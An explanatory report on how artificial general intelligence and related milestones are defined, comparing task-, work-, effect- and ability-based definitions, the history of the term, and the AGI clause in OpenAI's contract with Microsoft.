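# AI that can do every cognitive task humans can: definitions, forms and feasibility

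## What it means for AI to do everything a human mind can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things people do by thinking. For most of the field's history, each system did one such thing, such as playing chess or reading handwritten postcodes. This report is about AI that can do all or nearly all of the cognitive tasks humans do. A cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in thinking, perceiving, learning or communicating, such as drafting a contract. Tasks whose difficulty lies in bodily strength or dexterity, such as carrying a sofa upstairs, are not included.

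Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on the threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of which tasks it can do.

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and attributes part of this variety to the different purposes the definitions serve. Engineers want a goal to build towards, other researchers want to study effects on society, and lawmakers want a category they can specify in a statute. A definition that suits one group may be of little use to the others.

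### Where the idea came from

In August 1955 four researchers, including the mathematicians John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their proposal was apparently the first text to contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the project on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture covers everything the mind does, but the proposal did not specify how well a machine had to do these things or whose abilities it had to match.

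In 1964, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Good's argument depends on the word "all" because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore also surpass them at designing its successors.

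The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is newer, and two groups of people came up with it independently. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the military consequences of new technology, Gubrud (1997) used it for AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. People could use such systems "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle.

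Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. But its opposite, "weak AI", sounded insulting to existing programs, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about minds. Goertzel was not fully happy with "general" either, because every real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

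The term has since spread well beyond that circle. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed much the same personal view. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg called such declarations premature. The institute he co-directs defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

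Some computer scientists avoid the term "AGI" because it is vague, according to Fortune (2026). Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that this vagueness is convenient for people who use the term to raise money. They may be right about the motives, but we can still say fairly exactly what a definition must specify before anyone can check it.

### Five choices in every definition

Definitions of this kind are based on coverage, the share of a stated set of human tasks that an AI performs at or above a stated human level. Applying one requires specifying five things: the set of tasks, the humans the AI is compared with, the level of performance required, the share of tasks the AI must perform at that level, and what counts as part of the AI system. Most published definitions specify only two or three of these.

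Definitions differ on which tasks AI must be able to do. OpenAI's charter limits them to economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which also includes many tasks that nobody pays for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that Hassabis's wording seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves them out on purpose and reserves a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people. With or without physical tasks, testers can only use a sample because the full list is endless, a weakness that *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) finds in every definition based on breadth of tasks.

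The comparator is the human or group that a tester measures the AI against. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts about machines that could do most jobs as well as "a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human level" has no fixed reference point. This is a good argument against the bare phrase, but it has less force against a definition that names a group, such as the median adult or the leading specialists in each field. The choice of group still matters a great deal. No single person is the best at law, topology and Mandarin poetry, so a machine that has to match the best expert at every task must do something no human has ever done.

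How well an AI performs is a separate question from whom it is compared with, because it might equal the median adult, narrowly beat that adult or far outperform everyone. Performance is also separate from breadth. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text), which were general but barely articulate. A complete definition would also specify the conditions of the comparison, including cost, since an AI might match a translator's work but cost a thousand times as much.

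Definitions also differ in how many tasks an AI must be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what "most" means, and also gives a stricter definition that requires AI to equal top professionals at "virtually all cognitive tasks". The highest level of a five-level scale by the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is stricter still, because it requires an AI to handle all human cognitive tasks. The difference between "virtually all" and "all" is significant because, under "all", a system that can't do one task is disqualified even if it can do every other.

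Several of these choices can change at once. Legg's scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, begins with "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as composing a symphony or developing a new scientific theory. Moving from minimal to full AGI adds tasks and also changes the comparison from ordinary people to the most gifted.

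The fifth choice, the system boundary, is what counts as "the AI": one model, one model with its tools, or many cooperating systems. Authors discuss this choice least. OpenAI's charter uses "systems" and Hassabis said "a system", but it is not clear that the difference was meant to matter.

### Coverage as a fraction

The five choices fit into one short formula:

coverage = (number of listed tasks on which the AI reaches the required level) ÷ (number of listed tasks)

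The task list determines the denominator of the fraction. The comparator and the performance level together define "reaches the required level" for each task, and the boundary determines whose results count. The required share is the value the fraction must reach, which is more than 1/2 for "most", exactly 1 for "all", and an unstated value close to 1 for "virtually all".

Suppose the list has six tasks: proving theorems (1), writing software (2), writing essays (3), translating speech (4), interpreting photographs (5) and planning a delivery route (6). Three systems exist. System A reaches the required level on tasks 1 to 3, B on tasks 3 to 5, and C on tasks 5 and 6.

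| What counts as "the AI" | Tasks covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 2, 3 | 3/6 |
| B alone | 3, 4, 5 | 3/6 |
| C alone | 5, 6 | 2/6 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/6 |
| A, B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6/6 |

Together the systems cover the whole list, but no single system covers more than half of it. Two people could therefore agree on every entry in this table and still disagree about whether AI can do everything, because one might mean a single system and the other all AI systems combined.

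The last row assumes that somebody or something sends each task to the right system, which may itself be a hard cognitive task. It also relies on the list containing no task that needs two systems' abilities at once. A seventh task of that kind might be to prove that new route-planning software always finds the shortest route. It is an open question whether A and C could do this by exchanging messages.

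The fraction also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester splits theorem-proving into five branches of mathematics, all of which A can do, the list grows to ten tasks, and A covers seven. A now does "most" of the tasks instead of half, although its abilities haven't changed. Müller and Bostrom had a similar problem. They later thought it might have been better to specify whether "most professions" meant most existing professions, each counted equally, or the professions in which most people work.

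Real systems also raise the boundary question. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on it with the standard connecting software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Within days of the Astra announcement, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The proof had not yet been independently scrutinised when the AGI Society wrote. The AGI Society declines to credit the work to Astra, which is correct if the claim is about Astra. A claim about what AI as a whole can do depends on whether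 the proof holds, regardless of which model produced it.

### Performing a task and understanding it

The fraction does not depend on what goes on inside the system. A machine that gives sound legal advice covers that task whether or not it understands the law as a lawyer does or has any experiences. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that such systems did not have to be "conscious". Morris and colleagues, who proposed an influential scale of AGI levels in 2023, took the same position. *Defining AI Agents* summarises them as saying that AGI need not show consciousness or sentience, and that its performance matters rather than the process behind it.

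In conversation, people tend to conflate doing every cognitive task with having a mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something else, such as whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. The thesis that philosophers call "strong AI" links the two ideas by holding that we should attribute a mind to any system that behaves as if it had one. Someone can reject that thesis and still expect AI to do every task on the list.

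Some researchers object to judging a system only by its results. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to become competent; it would read far less than people do and learn better. A coverage score does not measure how much data a system needed to learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* adds that a very large collection of narrow abilities could nearly satisfy a definition based on breadth and still lack whatever the definition was meant to capture.

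How serious this objection is depends on whether a lack of understanding ever affects results. If it makes a system fail when a familiar problem appears in an unfamiliar form, a task list with enough such problems will expose the failure, and coverage will fall. If it never affects performance, the disagreement is about the nature of minds, and a system could reach full coverage whichever side is right.

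### Three questions about feasibility

People who ask whether such AI is "feasible" may be asking whether it is possible in principle, whether known methods are enough to build it, or when it will arrive. It is possible in principle if logic, physics and the limits of computation do not rule it out, even if nobody knows how to build it today.

The Dartmouth proposal contains an answer to each. Its conjecture is about possibility in principle. On methods, McCarthy and colleagues judged that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the capacity of the machines. On timing, they hoped that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a summer. The conjecture can be true even if that hope was badly wrong.

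A proof that such AI is impossible in principle would also settle whether today's methods can produce it and when it will arrive. Evidence that today's methods will fall short settles only the question about methods, because somebody may find better ones, perhaps soon. Nor would a long wait for such AI be evidence that it is impossible. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* distinguishes people who doubt that AGI is feasible at all from those who think it possible but doubt that anyone will build it soon with existing approaches.

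In a survey run in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs, and 32.5% of respondents included methods that were then completely unknown. They asked separately by what year such machines would be as likely as not to exist, and only 4.1% ticked "never".

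## Defining advanced AI by tasks, jobs and economic effect

Defining advanced AI by the range of tasks it covers requires a list of tasks. Employers have already made one by dividing much of human activity into occupations, and they have put a price on each occupation and found ways to tell good work from bad. The best argument for defining advanced AI by the work it can do is that people can agree on whether work is done well even if they disagree about what thinking is. A bank, for example, could judge a machine's audit in the same way it judges a human auditor's.

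Müller and Bostrom chose a definition based on behaviour because they considered "human-level intelligence" an elusive notion that put respondents off. They also coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because "AGI" was already associated with particular groups and opinions.

It is also harder to train an AI system narrowly for a job than for a test, because jobs keep producing cases that nobody wrote down in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adopts a work-based definition because it emphasises measurable performance, and reports that AI systems often max out the leading tests within two years of the tests' release. Test questions have also leaked into training data.

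### Five definitions compared

Müller and Bostrom define HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys kept the name but set a stricter standard. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. In their definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked other respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which somebody could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

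OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's *AGI*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for AI that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

| Definition | Tasks | Comparator | Level required | Share | What counts as "the AI" |
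|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Human professions | A typical human | At least as good | Most | One machine intelligence |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Tasks of every kind | Human workers | Better and cheaper | All | Unaided machines |
| FAOL | Occupations | Human workers | Better and cheaper | All | Unaided machines, possibly different ones for each occupation |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Humans | Better | Most | Highly autonomous systems |
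| Top-expert-dominating AI | Cognitive tasks | Top human experts | At least as good | Virtually all | Not specified |

These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. Top-expert-dominating AI needs the most skill. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets nearly the same standard and compares a system that meets it to a large group of top experts combined. But top-expert-dominating AI could still fall short of FAOL because it couldn't drive a lorry or remove an appendix. FAOL also allows a separate machine for each occupation, so the world could reach it without any one machine meeting Müller and Bostrom's much lower standard.

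Only the two definitions from Grace and colleagues mention cost, so the other three would admit a machine however expensive it was to run.

Müller and Bostrom's trouble with the word "most" is worse in OpenAI's charter, because one can also count economically valuable work by what people pay for it. Imagine an economy with three occupations and an AI that can do two of them:

| Occupation | Workers | Wage per worker | Total wages | Can the AI do it? |
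|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 70 | $20,000 | $1.4 million | No |
| Programming | 20 | $100,000 | $2 million | Yes |
| Law | 10 | $200,000 | $2 million | Yes |

The AI covers two-thirds of the occupations and 74% of the wages, but only 30% of the workers. It is therefore AGI when measured by occupations or wages, but not when measured by workers.

Prices also change once AI is on the market. Suppose competition cuts the total price of programming and legal work by 90%, from $4 million to $400,000, while the amount of work stays the same. Cleaning then accounts for $1.4 million of the $1.8 million people spend on work. Measured in current prices, the AI's coverage falls from 74% to 22%, although its abilities haven't changed. To be usable, the charter's definition would have to fix the list of work and its prices at a date before AI began to change them.

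### Every task and every occupation

The researchers who answered the survey put FAOL about seventy years later than HLMI. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so it seems that machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. On that reading, FAOL can't come later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The way they framed the questions may be responsible. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first had to consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Picturing a surgeon at work may make obstacles easier to imagine than reading the abstract phrase "every task" does.

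HLMI and FAOL could also really differ. A job includes the work that connects its tasks, such as deciding what to do first or noticing that today's complaint has the same cause as last month's late delivery. Read literally, "every task" includes this work, so HLMI still implies FAOL. But if respondents thought only of tasks that would fit in an exam question, HLMI is the easier milestone.

Passing work between machines also costs money. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, and a person charges $5 for each, or $100 for the whole job. Specialised machines do each task for $4, but each of the 19 handoffs between them costs $2, so their total is 20 × $4 plus 19 × $2, or $118. The machines cost more than the person for the whole job, even though they are cheaper at every task. A single machine that did all 20 tasks would avoid the handoff costs, which is one reason the system boundary matters even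 in a definition about labour.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some roles are a problem for all these definitions because the law, or the people being served, require a human. The law reserves jury service for people, so a machine could not be a juror even if it weighed evidence more accurately than any jury. Parishioners might want a human to hear their confessions even if a machine wrote better sermons than their priest. If such roles counted in full, no AI could ever do "all" human work, however capable it became.

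Grace and colleagues therefore told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks and occupations "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, but a broad reading could exclude most of nursing, psychotherapy and primary teaching, which would make FAOL much easier to reach.

One way to limit the exclusion is to have people compare the human's work with the machine's without knowing which is which. If they still prefer the human's, the machine is worse at the task and the failure should count against it. The exclusion applies only if the preference appears after they learn who did the work. This test would work for a sermon or a letter of advice, but not for a nurse's care at a bedside, where nobody could disguise the difference.

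Whether to count physical work is a simpler question. HLMI and FAOL include it, and the same survey included questions about when AI would be able to fold laundry and wire a house. A definition limited to cognitive tasks excludes it, but anyone applying that definition then has to divide jobs that mix the two. For example, an electrician works out where a fault is and then pulls new cable through a wall. An AI that diagnoses the fault from photographs does only the cognitive part, so the customer still needs an electrician to replace the cable.

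### Why "virtually all" falls short of "all"

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that its definition of AGI is useless unless it specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared the problem to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where going from 98% to 99% is much harder than it sounds. Whether the last few percent of human tasks are also the hardest is an empirical question. But even if they are no harder than the rest, they matter out of proportion to their number, as simple arithmetic shows.

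Suppose a job takes 40 hours and AI does 95% of it instantly. A person still has to do the other two hours, so the job goes 40 ÷ 2 = 20 times faster, and no improvement in the AI's part can raise that figure. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI takes over and s is how many times faster than a person it works. When the AI is instantaneous, p/s is zero and the speedup reaches its limit of 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 2 for a share of 50%, 10 for 90%, 20 for 95% and 100 for 99%. At 100% the speedup has no limit. If the AI is only ten times faster than a person, taking over 95% of the job speeds it up just under sevenfold.

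The calculation assumes the human part stays the same, but a firm might split the two remaining hours between several people, which would finish the job sooner without saving labour. It might also drop the part that AI can't do, if customers will accept the work without it. A twentyfold gain would be enormous by any historical standard, but with AI doing 95% of the work, every job would still need somebody. That need disappears only at 100%, so a definition that says "virtually all" leaves open whether human labour is scarce and valuable or unnecessary.

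The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also defines superintelligence loosely, as AI that is much better than the best humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks", without stating what percentage of tasks that means. Its definition of a narrower milestone, the automated coder, avoids this vagueness by using a choice that a company could actually face. An AI counts as an automated coder when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI. This definition doesn't quite require full automation, because a company could make that choice while its engineers remained better at a few things.

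### Defining AI by its effect

The rival concept, transformative AI, is defined by its effect on society rather than by a list of tasks. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the threshold as a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Those revolutions increased economic growth many times over, as *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?* notes.

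The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists several variants. One requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Another, from the researchers Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, grades AI by whether it affects one sector of the economy, affects all sectors, or causes changes so deep that people have to rethink how they measure human progress.

Governments ultimately care about effects, and a definition based on effects avoids the arguments about typical humans and top experts. However, an AI could meet a definition based on effects without meeting one based on abilities, or the reverse. The steam engine could do almost no human tasks, yet it helped transform the world. Similarly, an AI that could only design materials would fail all five definitions in the first table, but it might well be transformative if its designs made electricity nearly free.

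A very capable AI could also have little economic effect at first. It might match the best expert at every cognitive task but need so many chips that the world could run only a few thousand copies, and the law might require a licensed person to sign every diagnosis, contract and building plan. This AI would be top-expert-dominating, but the economy might look much the same for some years. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* allows for such cases by rating adoption and worker displacement separately. AI progress continues in two of its scenarios, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear in one, while AI displaces them in the other.

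Ajeya Cotra's "virtual professional" connects the two approaches. Cotra describes it as a program that can do most remote jobs, and offers it as an example of a system that would have a transformative effect. That prediction could be wrong if adoption were slow enough.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and attributes part of the disagreement about dates to people confusing the three. But it describes full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were explicitly told in the survey question to set adoption aside.

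### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

A contract tests a definition more severely than a survey does, because the parties gain or lose money depending on whether it applies. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI (OpenAI, 2019). According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

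The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract used the charter's wording, except that it changed "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". Read strictly, the singular wording would have stopped OpenAI from counting several specialised systems together to reach the threshold.

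The charter doesn't specify who decides whether AGI has been reached. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone made that decision, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as adding to the work-based definition rather than replacing it. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

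Profit is much easier to check than the range of human tasks a system can do, but it doesn't measure that range. A system that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion. If three competitors sold equally good systems that could do every human task, each might earn very little, because competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them.

By March 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI had both publicly questioned treating AGI as a single event. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to award themselves an AGI milestone, according to The Decoder. OpenAI wrote that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

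However, the contract still depended on such an event. Under the revision that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel's verdict now had fewer consequences, since Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. But revenue sharing would end when the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever was sooner. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the definition and the process hadn't changed.

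Two months later they abandoned both. The amendment OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause has been removed, and The Decoder reports that it has. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement.

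The two companies tried a profit figure and a panel of experts before they settled on fixed dates, which is fair evidence that the charter's definition was too loose to decide a question worth billions of dollars. It doesn't prove that the definition is meaningless, because the companies had commercial reasons for ending the clause. OpenAI, for example, gained the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

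Even a precise definition can quickly become outdated. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes American export controls from the 1990s that defined a "high-performance computer" by an exact number of operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

### Whose interests the definitions serve

Hanna and Bender cite the $100 billion threshold in arguing that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe following. In their view, the term lets companies claim that a program good at one thing, predicting words, can run science or fill gaps in social services. Huxiu's article makes a milder criticism, observing that four leading definitions all come from people who want to build such systems and who therefore set the standard they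 are trying to meet. It adds that these people are also the best qualified to describe what they are building.

The criticism is strongest when whoever writes a definition also decides whether it applies, as OpenAI's board did until October 2025. It is weaker against work-based definitions in general. Müller and Bostrom were academics running a survey, most of Grace's colleagues worked at universities or at the research group AI Impacts, and none of them stood to gain $100 billion. Outsiders can also check whether a work-based definition has been met. If a company announces that its AI outperforms people at most paid work, economists can list the occupations and test the claim, whatever the company hoped to gain.

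Companies can also have conflicting interests in how AGI is defined. OpenAI had a reason to want a definition that was easy to meet, because declaring AGI early would have freed it from its obligations to Microsoft. The profit threshold protected Microsoft by pushing that declaration years into the future.

The choice of tasks is harder to defend, because "economically valuable work" counts only work that somebody pays for. It leaves out a daughter's care for her father, even though it includes the same care when a nurse gives it to a stranger. A company that sells AI to employers has little reason to object to that omission. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI, which covers "every task", would include the daughter's work.

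## Defining advanced AI by mental abilities and by learning

A list of human tasks is never complete, and it goes out of date. A list of every occupation in 1980 would have left out web designers, and a machine that can do everything on today's list might fail at a new task. People can handle new tasks because they use the same abilities for all of them, such as reading, remembering and reasoning. A definition could therefore name those abilities instead of listing tasks.

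Nobody can observe an ability directly, so testers set a few tasks and infer from the results how the machine would do on other tasks. Psychologists have more than a century of data to support that inference for people, but it is less clear that the inference works for machines.

### Levels of performance and generality

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) propose a "living benchmark", a test to which people keep adding tasks, because the list of possible tasks is endless. The benchmark would include metacognitive tasks, which concern the system's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They consider learning essential because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use.

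"Levels of AGI" classifies AI on a grid. The rows are levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
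| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (the shapes of proteins) | None yet |

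The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. For example, testers would compare an AI's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier definitions of AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI".

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They decline to give a number, though the choice can change a system's rating. Suppose an AI's results on ten tasks fall at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 97, 95, 94, 92, 91, 75, 60, 30 and 10. If six tasks out of ten are enough, it is an Expert AGI, because its sixth-best result is above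 the 90th percentile. If it needs eight tasks, it is only Competent, and if it needs nine, it is Emerging.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines whether definitions of AGI could settle a dispute, also finds that the grid has no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that those decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that designed it. Having several levels does, however, make it harder for anyone to redefine AGI by moving a single threshold. Morris and colleagues did not supply a test themselves because they wanted other organisations and disciplines to help build it.

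The grid has six rows but only two columns, so it puts a system that plays several board games in the same column as one that plays only Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees. Above a zero level for systems that can't do any task, they distinguish five:

| Level | What the AI can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
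| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives of it | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in every domain | None |

This scale doesn't specify how many domains there are or how well a system must perform in each. It puts both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer, at G.3. Generality is only one of the four properties Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade, and they place Claude one level above ChatGPT on the other three (autonomy, effect on the surroundings and complexity of goals). The full scheme therefore distinguishes the two systems, but measuring how much of human cognition an AI covers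 still requires a finer scale of generality.

### A score from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues published in October 2025, gives AI systems a percentage score. To count as AGI, a system must at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The standard is a single adult, so the system doesn't need the combined expertise of all professions.

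The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built with factor analysis. They give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group is evidence of an underlying ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this model, explicitly or implicitly.

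Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%. The table shows a typical test of each ability and the points they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | A typical test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
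| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
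| Auditory processing | Judge whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the one for adapting to feedback.

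The definition describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can set tasks of those kinds, use the best tests available at the time and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, especially if graders reword them. But two graders may arrive at different totals, a drawback Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score measures a 2025 model rather than today's AI.

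### How an average hides a zero

Of two hypothetical systems, X scores 10 out of 10 for nine abilities and 0 for long-term memory storage, while Y scores 9 for all ten.

X: 9 × 10 + 0 = 90%

Y: 10 × 9 = 90%

Suppose both work as bookkeepers. On Monday a client explains that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. On Thursday Y will probably remember this, but X will pay the supplier twice unless somebody explains it again. Hendrycks and colleagues use a system like X as a warning, comparing its condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

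They also compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, this suggests scoring a system by its lowest ability, which would give X 0 and Y 9. But it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0, hiding the large improvement between them. No single number can show both how limited a system is by its weakest ability and how much it has improved overall. This problem only affects scores below 100%, because a system with a zero in any ability can't reach 100%.

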